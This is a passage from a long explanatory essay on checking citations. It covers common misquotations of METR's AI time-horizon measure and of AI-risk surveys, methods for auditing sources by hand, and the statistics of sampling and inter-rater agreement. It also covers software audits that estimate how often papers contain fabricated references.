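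The hours in the result measure how long the tasks take people. Many readers instead take them as the length of time an AI can work by itself, a reading that Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, rejected in a note on common misunderstandings that he published through METR in January 2026. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than a person would, so a model with a five-hour horizon might complete a five-hour task in 20 minutes. Another model might run for two days without finishing anything useful, which would add nothing to its horizon.

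A model can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon, so people can't hand over all of them. A hypothetical model with a four-hour horizon and *β* = 1 would succeed only 67 percent of the time on a two-hour task. It would reach 80 percent on one-hour tasks and, according to the curve, 99 percent on tasks of about two and a half minutes. Kwa warns against trusting the curve at such high success rates. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, and the original paper had only about 170 tasks in total.

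The horizons for other success rates come from the same curve, so getting better at long tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon. Suppose the invented model improves at very long tasks, and this flattens the curve to *β* = 0.8 while the 50 percent horizon stays at four hours. Its 20 percent horizon rises from 16 hours to about 23, but its 80 percent horizon falls from an hour to 42 minutes, even though the model is no worse at short tasks. For this reason Kwa advises against treating the 20 and 80 percent horizons as independent measurements.

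Writers often drop the margin of error as well. In the note, Kwa gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, as about 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is 11 times the lower. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, so a claim that one model is 10 percent ahead of another on this measure means very little.

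The type of task matters even more. When METR applied its method to other areas, it found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon for such work would have been three to seven minutes. The claim "AI can do five-hour tasks" is therefore wrong without the words "in software and research".

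### Whether the graph itself is wrong

These are all errors in how people cite the measurement. Whether the measurement is a good guide to what AI can do is a separate question.

Critics have good reasons for doubt, and Kwa accepts several of them. METR mostly builds tasks that current models fail but might manage within a year or two, which could bias its choice of tasks. It also needs tasks that a computer can grade. AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks, so the models may do better on them than on ordinary work. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while real jobs are often vague, depend on knowledge of a large existing project and involve other people.

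Some evidence from outside METR also fits poorly with the idea that longer tasks are harder for AI. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect how many hours it takes, but price didn't correlate with the models' success rate, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

The human times are uncertain too. METR left out failed attempts by the professionals it hired, and top engineers would have been faster. Averaging the successful times differently would raise the human times by about 25 percent.

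These choices matter less for the trend than for any single model. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the measured rate of growth would be the same. Kwa therefore still defends the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six to seven months. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR has only estimates of human times for most of its longer tasks. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

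Anyone who cites a forecast based on the trend should also state the growth rate it assumes. The original paper extended the trend in a straight line on a logarithmic scale to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That date assumes the older, slower rate. Kwa also writes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. Starting from 4 hours and 49 minutes, a model would reach 167 hours in about three years at the slower rate and about a year and a half at the faster one.

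Even a horizon of several months would be hard to interpret. Most projects of that length involve regular feedback from other people, and none of METR's tasks had the model work with a human. So it isn't clear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who has a manager, or one who works entirely alone. Kwa, who defends his paper on most other points, calls speculation about such horizons "fraught".

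### Versions that keep the conditions

| Common version | Condition in the source | What the common version drops | Faithful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see a 10% or higher risk that AI will wipe out humanity | Authors at two conferences answered a question on loss of control that included severe disempowerment | Population, cause and part of the outcome | In a 2022 survey of machine-learning authors, 81 of the 162 who answered gave at least a 10% chance that inability to control AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. |
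| The extinction question had a 4% response rate | Only a random part of the participants received the question | Random assignment | The survey had a 17% response rate, and 162 people answered this question because only some of the participants received it. |
| AI researchers estimate a 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years | The figure is a mean, and the outcome includes severe disempowerment | Median and part of the outcome | In 2023, researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI within 100 years. |
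| AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 | The forecast gives a 50% chance, covers tasks and assumes that science continues undisrupted | Probability, assumption and the later forecast for occupations | In 2023, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047 if science continued undisrupted, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. |
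| Claude Opus 4.5 can work alone for almost five hours | The hours are human working time, at a 50% success rate, on software and research tasks | Unit, success rate, type of task and margin of error | As of January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% chance of completing software and research tasks that take skilled people about five hours, with a confidence interval for that length of roughly 2 to 20 hours. |

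## How to audit a text by hand

A reader can look for errors like these with only a spreadsheet and access to the sources, but it takes time. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, writes in *what comes after epistemic spot checks* (2019) that thoroughly checking a single paragraph of a published paper took 10 to 20 hours. Comparing a claim with its source is usually faster than checking whether the claim is true, as Van Nostrand did, but few people can check every citation in a long report.

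This procedure works for most reports and forum posts:

1. List the claims that have citations, and pair each claim with every source that the author cites for it.
2. Mark the load-bearing citations.
3. Split compound claims into parts that could be true or false separately.
4. Open the source itself, in the version the author used.
5. Find the passage that supports the claim or comes closest to it.
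6. Compare the two for population, quantity, time, certainty and causal wording.
7. Record a verdict together with the passage.
8. If the source only reports someone else's finding, repeat steps 4 to 7 with the earlier source.
9. Ask the author about apparent errors before publishing.

### Finding the claims that matter

In *Adding a simple log to in-text citations to strengthen information literacy*, Tamas and Kamminga (2026) describe teaching citation checking to master's students at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. They suggest an exercise for finding the citations the main conclusion depends on most. The reader scores each citation by what would happen to that conclusion if the citation were bad, from 0 if nothing would change to 10 if the conclusion would collapse. A second person then repeats one of the assessments to see whether the scores match.

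In an exercise they had not yet tried in class, Tamas and Kamminga rank an article's conclusions by the average score of their citations. The highest score is a better guide, because an average can hide a weak point. A conclusion with one citation scored 10 and nine scored 0 averages only 1, even though it would not hold if that one source failed.

The next step is to check sentences that make more than one claim. Suppose a think tank argues in a report that AI will replace most professional translators by 2030. It writes, "AI translates as accurately as professionals and has cut translators' incomes by a third," and cites a survey of translators' incomes. The survey can support the claim about incomes but not the one about accuracy.

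Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also leave some out. To test *GANDR* (2026), a system that checks legal answers, two annotators labeled 148 claims that software had extracted from longer texts. They judged only the extracted claims, so nobody could tell from their labels whether the software had dropped any. Someone who splits claims by hand can catch omissions by rereading the original sentence and checking that the list covers all of it.

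### Reading the source

In *Don't cite sources you haven't read*, the statistician Andrew Gelman advises readers to look at a cited study themselves, because other writers sometimes describe it wrongly. A commenter on the post points to an old convention for sources that a writer can't get. In a 1960 paper on flower color, N.W. Simmonds marked one reference "Not seen" and named the book that had cited it. An auditor who can't get a source should record "cannot be checked" and not rely on someone else's summary.

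It helps to save a copy of the version of a web page one reads, because the page may disappear before anyone can repeat the check. In *L-MARS* (2025), a study of AI systems for legal questions, a language model compared claims with web pages, and a person later rechecked 65 of the claims. For 15 claims, the model had reached the page but the person couldn't, and for another 10 the reverse was true. The sample deliberately included many unreachable pages, so such mismatches are probably less common in general.

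Searching the source for a number or key term is quick, but it misses paraphrases and may miss support in a table or figure. It is also harder to show that support is absent than that it is present. Tamas and Kamminga recommend that auditors report how they searched. For example, an auditor might write, "Searched the full text for 'income' and 'earnings' and read the results section and appendix."

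Suppose the survey in the translation report covered freelance members of one association, and a third of them said they had earned less in 2023 than in 2022. Comparing it with the claim that AI "has cut translators' incomes by a third" turns up several differences:

| | Claim in the report | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Translators | Freelance members of one association |
| Quantity | Incomes fell by a third | A third of respondents earned less |
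| Time | Up to now | 2023 compared with 2022 |
| Certainty | Established fact | Respondents' own accounts |
| Cause | AI | No question about the cause |

The survey does not support this claim because it contains no figure for the size of the fall and nothing that links the fall to AI. A hurried checker might still pass the claim because "a third" appears in both texts.

Real cases can be harder to notice. One author who answered the survey by Wakeling and colleagues had reported a strong correlation, but the citing paper presented it as causation. Another complained that a citing paper accurately described how certain immune cells clear debris but omitted that the finding applied only to the young.

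A source can also support a claim that doesn't apply to the case being argued. Tamas and Kamminga give the example of a paper on how much water dairy herds in Kenya need. The paper could cite a Dutch study accurately and still mislead, because Dutch cows produce a different amount of milk. The auditor should mark such a citation as supported and note separately that the finding may not apply.

### Keeping a log and following the chain

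A log lets other people recheck the verdicts quickly. The Wageningen students submitted their sources and a spreadsheet with three columns: the sentence in their report, the source's file name and the supporting statement in the source. All 32 groups matched quotes from their report with quotes from sources, but only 12 named their files correctly. An auditor also needs columns for the verdict, the page number and the date of the version.

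Tracing citations back to their original sources is most useful when several seem to support the same point. In the 2023 forum post *Propaganda or Science*, the writer 1a3orn audited a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI arguing that some highly capable AI models are too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn followed every one of its citations about biological weapons.

The paper sometimes claimed more than its sources supported. For example, it cited OpenAI's GPT-4 system card to show that the model could re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds", but the closest passage 1a3orn found described the compounds only as "publicly available online".

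Other citations led to weak evidence. One was an overview of how language models might help people misuse biology, which contained no experiments and left open whether the models taught the subject better than search engines. 1a3orn concluded that the case rested on statements from Anthropic, whose data outsiders couldn't see, and on a single experiment without a control group.

Most of these are complaints about how strong the evidence was in 2023, and an auditor should keep them separate from miscitations. The overview does discuss the risk, so an auditor who checked only whether the claim was in the source would accept the citation. 1a3orn also overreached by assuming, without checking, that the paper's other citations were of similar quality, and by calling the citations propaganda.

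Asking the author before publishing can prevent mistakes in the audit. Arb corrected its audit of the superforecaster claim only after emailing Good Judgment. Authors don't always give a useful reply. In *Review of Examine.com’s vitamin write-ups*, Van Nostrand recounts that three emails to a supplement website failed to get a simple question across.

A question about ancient Sparta went better. The historian Bret Devereaux had written that Sparta consisted of five villages, but the sources Van Nostrand found gave four. Devereaux explained that he was counting a village that had joined later, and acknowledged that historians disagree about this.

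An auditor can't assume that the cited authors would already have objected to a bad citation. Only 11.3 percent of the researchers Wakeling and colleagues surveyed had ever taken action over a bad citation, usually by writing to the citing authors. Several of those who complained reported that nothing changed.

### A random sample or the load-bearing citations

An auditor who can't check every citation has to decide whether to estimate the share of bad citations in the text, which takes a random sample, or to test the argument, which means checking the citations its conclusion depends on.

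To draw a random sample, the auditor numbers all the claim-source pairs and selects from them with a random number generator. If the auditor sampled from the reference list instead, they would have to choose which claim to check whenever the author cites a source several times. The medical studies that Mogull reviewed made that choice in different ways.

Suppose 6 of 40 randomly chosen pairs are bad. That is 15 percent, but a different 40 could easily have given another figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

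(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the rate in the sample, *n* is the number of pairs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 40, the formula gives 18.1 ± 11.0 percent, or about 7 to 29 percent. The report's rate of serious citation errors might therefore be about the same as the 8 percent in a typical medical article, or more than three times as high.

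The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 4 to 26 percent here. It fails when the auditor finds no errors, because it gives an interval from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval is 0 to 9 percent when the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 40.

Halving the width of the interval requires checking about four times as many pairs. If 24 of 160 pairs are bad, the rate is again 15 percent and the interval is 10 to 21 percent. For a short text with 50 or 60 pairs, checking them all makes more sense.

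However, a random sample is a poor test of the argument. If a report has 200 claim-source pairs and its argument depends on 10 of them, a random sample of 40 will include only about two of those 10, and has an 80 percent chance of missing any particular one. Checking only those 10 is an equally poor way to estimate the error rate for the whole report, since authors may take more care with them, or may overstate what a source shows where they most need its support. An auditor with enough time should do both checks and report the results separately.

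### Two judges and Cohen's kappa

No gold standard exists for deciding whether a citation is wrong, as Baethge and Jergas point out, so most of the medical studies they reviewed used two independent raters. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026) has a good example of how to organize this. The project built a dataset that links the limitations of scientific papers to later papers citing them, and audited it as follows:

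1. The researchers drew 400 entries at random, half from each part of the dataset.
2. Two annotators judged every entry independently. They saw both papers and the relevant passages, but not the verdict that software had already given.
3. A third person settled the 62 disagreements, seeing both labels but not who had given which.

In the end, 348 of the 400 entries passed. That is 87 percent, with a Wilson interval of 83 to 90 percent.

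The rate at which two judges agree can overstate how reliable they are, because two people who pass almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), where *A* is the share of cases on which they agree and *C* is the share expected by chance.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two AI systems that answer questions from research papers. Two annotators judged whether the cited passages supported 100 of the systems' claims. The published rates imply these counts:

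| | Second annotator: supported | Second annotator: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: supported | 77 | 1 | 78 |
| First annotator: not supported | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The annotators agreed on 77 + 17 = 94 claims. If each had assigned the same number of each verdict at random, they would have agreed on (0.78 × 0.82) + (0.22 × 0.18), or 68 percent of the claims. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.81.

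Even with such high agreement, the choice of annotator can affect the results. The first annotator found support for 78 percent of each system's claims. The second found support for 78 percent of one system's claims and 86 percent of the other's, though that difference was not statistically significant.

Kappa is harder to interpret when errors are rare. Suppose two auditors each flag 4 of 100 citations, but only one citation is flagged by both. They again agree on 94 citations, but they would agree on about 92 by chance, so kappa is only 0.22. This effect also lowered kappa in *ProReviewer* (2026), a study of AI peer review, where two annotators agreed on 95 percent of labels but had a kappa of 0.66.

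In an extreme case from *Is this Citation on Point?*, three people judged the same ten legal citations. Kappa was −0.07, while Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to rare errors, was 0.85. Both figures are consistent with only two objections among the 30 ratings, each to a different citation.

The researchers blame the low kappa on the rarity of bad citations and conclude that the agreement was genuine. That is fair for the sound citations. But an audit is supposed to find bad citations, and if the objections did fall on different citations, no two people agreed that any particular citation was bad. Auditors should therefore publish the full table of counts along with kappa.

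Kappa also can't detect errors that both judges share. *GANDR* reports a high kappa of 0.85 but cautions that its two annotators, both collaborators on the project, may have had the same expectations. At least one judge should have no stake in the result.

### Asking the authors of the cited work

In their 2021 study, Pavlovic and colleagues checked citations of 27 papers. According to Wakeling and colleagues, members of the research team had written all 27. Three team members first reviewed the citations, and the team consulted a cited paper's first author only about possible errors.

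*Citation accuracy* (2026), an evidence summary for a citation-checking tool, gives the results for each phase:

| Phase | Papers cited | Citations checked | Inaccurate citations | Articles with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 14 | 2,526 | 7.2% | 11.1% |
| Verification | 13 | 4,912 | 10.3% | 15.0% |

Together these give the overall inaccuracy rate of 9.2 percent. The most common error was citing a finding that the paper didn't contain, which accounted for 38.4 percent of the inaccuracies. Wrong numbers made up 16.6 percent and misinterpretations 15.4 percent. Between a fifth and a quarter of the inaccuracies were copied from earlier articles.

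This design probably makes the error rate too low. The cited authors could clear a citation that the reviewers suspected, but they couldn't object to one that the reviewers had passed. They also had a reason to be lenient, since researchers benefit from being cited. Any author who objected to a loss of nuance, though, would have raised the rate. An auditor who consults cited authors can reduce the first problem by including some citations that passed, without revealing which ones the reviewers suspected.

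### Epistemic spot checks

Van Nostrand developed "epistemic spot checks" to decide whether a nonfiction book deserves a reader's trust. The reader takes a few claims, usually from the opening pages, and looks them up. Unlike a citation audit, this mainly tests whether the claims are true, whatever source the author cites. According to *Epistemic Spot Check*, a short guide to the method, a reader who finds many mistakes in those pages should expect more in the rest of the book. If there are few or none, the author earns a little trust.

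The checked claims are not a random sample. Van Nostrand acknowledged choosing the ones about Sparta because they were easy to verify. For a 30-hour podcast series about the Jonestown massacre, Van Nostrand checked the 90-minute prologue and a few claims from later episodes that the argument depended on.

A handful of claims may be too few to judge a whole book. In the comments on *how's that epistemic spot check project coming*, one reader suggested that individual checks might be so noisy that facts about the author or publisher would predict a book's accuracy better.

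If five randomly chosen claims are all correct, the Wilson interval for the book's error rate still runs from 0 to 43 percent. If three of the five are wrong, it runs from 23 to 88 percent. Failing a check of this size is therefore decent evidence against a book, but passing is only weak evidence for it. Both intervals assume random sampling, so they may not hold for the whole book if the claims all come from the opening chapter, which may be more careful or more sweeping than the rest.

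A quick check can also miss a false claim. One book claimed that no ships were larger than Roman ones until the 15th century, and a web search seemed to confirm it. Van Nostrand caught the error only by thinking to look up Chinese ships, which had surpassed Roman ones in size about a century before European ships did. Three other people who checked the claim had accepted it.

A book with accurate details can still mislead by omission. *The Fate of Rome* by Kyle Harper and *The Fall of Rome* by Bryan Ward-Perkins both passed their spot checks almost flawlessly, yet they give very different explanations for the empire's collapse. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and six times in Ward-Perkins's. Van Nostrand later criticized spot-checking for favoring claims that are easy to prove over those that matter, and began looking for the facts that an author's main ideas depend on.

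### Reporting the result

To judge whether the errors should change readers' minds about the argument, the auditor removes the failed citations, corrects the partly supported claims and rereads it. The conclusion may stand unchanged if an independent source supports the claim whose citation failed. If a correction narrows a premise, the conclusion may have to be narrower too. If the only source for a necessary premise fails, the text no longer supports its conclusion, although the conclusion may still be true.

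For the invented report on translators, the result might read:

> Two auditors checked 40 of the report's 300 claim-source pairs, chosen at random. In six pairs (15 percent, 95 percent interval 7 to 29 percent), the source contradicted the claim or did not support it. The auditors agreed on 37 of the 40 pairs (kappa 0.72), and a third person settled the rest. They also checked all five citations that the main conclusion depends on, and two did not support their claims. The survey cited for a fall in incomes did not measure the size or cause of the fall, and the test cited for AI's accuracy covered only product manuals. Without these two citations, the report still shows that AI matches professionals on product manuals, but not that it will replace most translators by 2030. The author accepts the first error and disputes the second. The log contains every passage and verdict.

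## Checking whether a cited source exists

Hand audits take hours, but software can do one part of an audit in seconds by checking whether a cited work exists. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem report that their free program, RefChecker, scanned the papers of one conference for about four cents each. But programs like this often fail to find real works, so a failed search doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist.

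### How a program looks up a reference

Most of these programs follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the reference into title, authors, year, venue and identifier.
2. Follow the identifier, usually a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), to see whether it leads anywhere.
3. Search databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the title.
4. Compare the title and authors with the closest record.
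5. Decide whether the reference is genuine.

Splitting a reference into its parts fails most often with PDFs, which store the position of each character but usually don't mark which characters form a title. A line break can also split a DOI, and neighboring references can run together.

A DOI with one wrong digit may lead nowhere even though the cited work exists. A fabricated reference can also have a working DOI that belongs to another paper, and a program that tests only whether the link works will pass it.

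Databases omit some real works, especially government reports, software pages, blog posts and journals in languages other than English, and list some works that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear in the reference lists of other papers. The paper's own check accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so a fabricated reference could pass once enough authors had copied it.

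To compare titles, a program can count the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A common formula is

similarity = 100 × (1 − *d*/*L*)

where *d* is the number of changes and *L* is the length of the longer text. Turning "A Survey of Large Language Models", a real paper, into the invented title "A Study of Large Language Models" takes 4 changes in 33 characters, so the similarity is 88 percent. A program that accepts anything above 85 percent would pass the invented title. If the program instead fails to separate a title from the rest of the reference, a correct title can score very low. A 33-character title inside a 100-character reference can't score above 33 percent.

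The last step is easier if the program has a verdict for doubtful cases. With only two verdicts, it has to label every work it can't find as either genuine or fake. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which introduces the checker CiteTracer, sorts references into "real", "potential" and "hallucinated".

### How 17 percent became 0.14 percent

The first version of *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), an audit by H. Kemal İlter, a researcher at Bakırçay University in Turkey, went wrong at several of these steps. It examined 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers on large language models and generative AI, and reported in January that 939 of them (17.0 percent) were "phantoms", meaning that searches had not matched them to any existing work. A later re-audit, which used the papers' LaTeX source files, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14 percent), and none of the 939 phantoms turned out to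 be fabricated.

The first version sorted the citations as follows:

| Verdict | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2,259 | 41.0% |
| Real work found despite errors in the reference | 536 | 9.7% |
| Unknown | 1,780 | 32.3% |
| Phantom: only a partial match | 737 | 13.4% |
| Phantom: dead DOI | 154 | 2.8% |
| Phantom: no similar title found | 48 | 0.9% |

Most of the phantoms came from damaged text. The program set aside strings in which fewer than 10 percent of the characters were spaces, because PDF software often loses spaces when it garbles a reference. Less damaged strings went on to the title search, where 737 reached a similarity of 25 to 50 percent. İlter described these as real papers whose text the PDF software had corrupted, but still counted them in the headline figure. Their average similarity was 36.8 percent, about what one would expect if the program often compared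 a whole reference with a title.

The dead DOIs had a similar problem. By İlter's own count, at least 33 of the 154 broke off in the middle, including 29 for arXiv preprints. PDF software had probably cut them short, but İlter presented the dead DOIs as evidence that AI tools find the right title and then make up the identifier.

That left 48 citations with no similar title, which İlter classed as pure hallucinations. The program searched only Crossref and Semantic Scholar, so a work missing from both would look the same as an invented one. İlter acknowledged this limitation for the "unknown" citations, but it applies to the phantoms too.

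İlter also misread the trend, concluding that AI-related errors had settled at a stable level because the share of phantoms barely changed between September 2024 and January 2026. A constant fault in the software would have produced the same result. Running the program on papers from before ChatGPT would have distinguished the two explanations, but the sample contained none. Looking up 20 of the 939 phantoms by hand would probably have exposed the problem too.

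The statistics made the result look more solid than it was. The 95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 18 percent, covered sampling uncertainty but not errors in the checking. İlter argued that the true rate was probably higher, perhaps 27 percent, because some of the unknown citations might also be fabricated. Another calculation assumed that papers inherit citations at random from the previous generation, and that 17 percent become invalid each time. The share of valid citations would then halve in 3.7 generations, calculated as ln(0.5)/ln(1 − 0.17). With a rate of 0.14 percent, the same formula gives about 480 generations.

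Many researchers write their papers in LaTeX, and LaTeX files contain the references as plain text, so a program doesn't have to reconstruct them from the page. This also explains why the second total is so much larger. If both counts cover the same 50 papers, the PDF software lost or merged more than a third of the references. The Wilson interval for 13 of 9,012 is 0.08 to 0.25 percent, far from the original figure.

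Even with clean text, the checks missed mixed references, which combine a real work with invented authors. A program that relies on titles and DOIs will pass them because those parts are real. The first audit, for example, marked any reference with a working DOI as "valid", and its title search ignored the authors. Mixed references fit İlter's original idea that AI tools find real titles and invent other details, but they are far rarer than the first audit suggested.

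Comparing author lists lets a program catch references that name the wrong authors, but it also causes more false alarms. Many genuine references shorten the list to "et al.", reduce first names to initials or leave out a co-author.

### Larger audits

Zhao and colleagues avoided İlter's main mistake by measuring how often their program failed on papers from before ChatGPT. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

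The first search failed to match 4.9 percent of the references. Removing sources that weren't academic works cut this to 2.33 percent, and extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54 percent. A Google Scholar search then lowered it further. An auditor who stopped after the first search would have reported a rate more than three times as high as one who stopped just before the Google Scholar search.

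The share of remaining references that the program couldn't match had been stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues took that level as its normal error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025.

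This method can't identify which references are fabricated, and it assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed constant. That assumption could fail if databases are slower to index the newest works, which would raise the unmatched share in recent papers. But the excess was larger in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, so AI is probably the main cause. Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references among many sound ones, as would be expected if authors accepted some of an AI tool's suggestions without checking them.

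Few of these references seem to disappear later. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of non-existent citations in arXiv submissions pass its moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85 percent of the hallucinated citations remained.

In a 2026 Lancet paper, Topaz and colleagues reported 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, or one in every 24,000 references they checked. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes their method. They collected 125.6 million references from PubMed Central and checked the 97.1 million that had a DOI or PubMed number. They counted a reference as fabricated if the record for its identifier didn't match it and no major database contained its title.

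Part of the gap exists because the Lancet audit starts in January 2023, when fabricated references were rare. But even at the end of 2025, its rate was about 0.013 percent of checked references, a twentieth of what Zhao and colleagues had estimated for PubMed Central that August. The Lancet figure is almost certainly too low, because the audit did not check fabricated references that had no identifier. The higher estimate may include some ordinary matching errors.

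The Lancet audit is also easy to misquote. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose sixfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. The 12-fold increase that CIDRAP reported is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, as Tay, a data librarian at Singapore Management University, makes clear. It compares all of 2023 with only the last quarter of 2025. The audit also found 2,810 affected papers, of which 2,564, or 91 percent, had one or two fabricated references, but CIDRAP wrote that 91 percent of "2,564 papers affected" did.

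Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker on accepted papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and the computer security conference USENIX Security. They counted a reference only if the work didn't exist or its author list was substantially wrong, and ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small differences in names. This definition includes many of the mixed references that title searches miss.

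Usually, fewer than 1 percent of references appeared to be hallucinated. But each paper has dozens of references, and about one in 20 NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two that were probably hallucinated. Some award-winning papers had them too.

Other counts for such conferences are lower. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyzed 100 fabricated citations in 53 NeurIPS papers from 2025, which were about 1 percent of the papers accepted. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07 percent of 56,381 AI and security papers, though its sample goes back to 2020. RefChecker's figure is probably higher in part because it counts wrong author lists. It may also include false alarms, since even a low error rate produces many of them across a whole conference.

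| Audit | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| İlter, re-audit | AI survey papers | Fabricated reference | 0.14% of references |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | Unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT | 0.39% of references |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | Same | 0.27% of references |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, 2023 to early 2026 | Identifier doesn't match and title not found | 0.004% of checked references |
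| Russinovich and colleagues | Four AI and security conferences | No such work, or substantially wrong authors | Usually under 1% of references |
| *GhostCite* | AI and security papers, 2020–2025 | Invalid or fabricated citation | 1.07% of papers |

About one journal citation in twelve has no real support in its source. Fabricated references are much rarer than these miscitations in all of these audits, but they are becoming more common. A Dutch audit of over 136,000 articles, reported in DUB's *Ghost references more frequent in Dutch scientific articles*, found them in one article in 1,400 in 2023 and one in 200 in 2026.

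Many authors could catch nonexistent sources in their own reference lists but don't look. Of the 94 researchers whose survey answers *GhostCite* analyzed, 41.5 percent copied ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them.

### Genuine references flagged as fake

An author or editor who checks a single paper can't subtract a baseline error rate, so the verdict on each reference matters. Mistakes also have worse consequences now that arXiv can suspend authors for a year over invented references.

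*CiteAudit* tested AI models and specialized checkers on 2,889 genuine and 467 fake citations from real papers. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, flagged 1,379 (48 percent) of the genuine citations as fake. The citation checker from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, flagged 47 percent. The benchmark counted a citation as genuine only if all its main details were consistent with the official record, so sloppy references don't explain these false alarms.

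GPT-5.2 did much better on a second set, where it flagged none of the 3,586 genuine citations, all clean entries from official databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, did worse on the clean set, flagging 94 percent of the genuine citations there and 26 percent in the real-world set. A model's error rate on one set of references is therefore weak evidence of its error rate on another.

*CiteAudit* presents the results on the clean and real-world sets as strongly consistent, but its statistical test of consistency covers only how often GPTZero caught fake citations. GPTZero wrongly flagged 17 percent of genuine citations in the clean set and 47 percent in the real-world set.

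One likely cause of the errors is that the AI models didn't reliably search the web, even when told to. A model that answers from memory has no good way to distinguish an obscure paper from an invented one.

The project's own system uses separate AI agents to extract the citation's details, search the web, look up scholarly records and compare the results. In the revised paper, it flagged 5 percent of the genuine real-world citations and caught 95 percent of the fake ones. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports results from the paper's first version, in which the system caught every fake and flagged only 100 genuine citations. The revised system uses a different AI model for its verdicts. The system's developers ran both tests.

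Badalova and Mayr had no tool of their own in the comparison when they tested five free checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand:

| Checker | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test used references from only three documents, and 26 of the 33 problematic ones came from a single document. "Problematic" also covered wrong titles and DOIs, so the table doesn't show how well the checkers find fabricated references. Still, even the checker with the fewest false alarms flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references.

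RefChecker flagged half of the genuine references here but fewer than 1 percent of all references at most of the conferences. The difference probably depends on which messages count as flags. When RefChecker checked 26 of the references in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of an AI model, it produced 19 warnings and no errors. A manual check found that all 19 warnings came from differences between preprints and published versions or from different ways of writing the venue's name. The conference audit ignored such differences.

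A flag is therefore a good reason to search by hand but poor evidence of fabrication. The supposed publisher can provide stronger evidence. The AI Incident Database carries a report by The Times on an academic book with suspect citations. A checker called BibCheck couldn't match at least 11 of the 21 citations in the first chapter. Real works can also fail to match, as İlter's phantoms showed. But the book also cited a paper in the "Harvard AI Journal", and Harvard Business Review said that no such journal exists.

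### Cases in writing about AI

Some of the best-known cases involve texts about AI. The consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI agents, *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, in October 2025 and had withdrawn it by June 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the Financial Times that KPMG's report misdescribed their use of AI.

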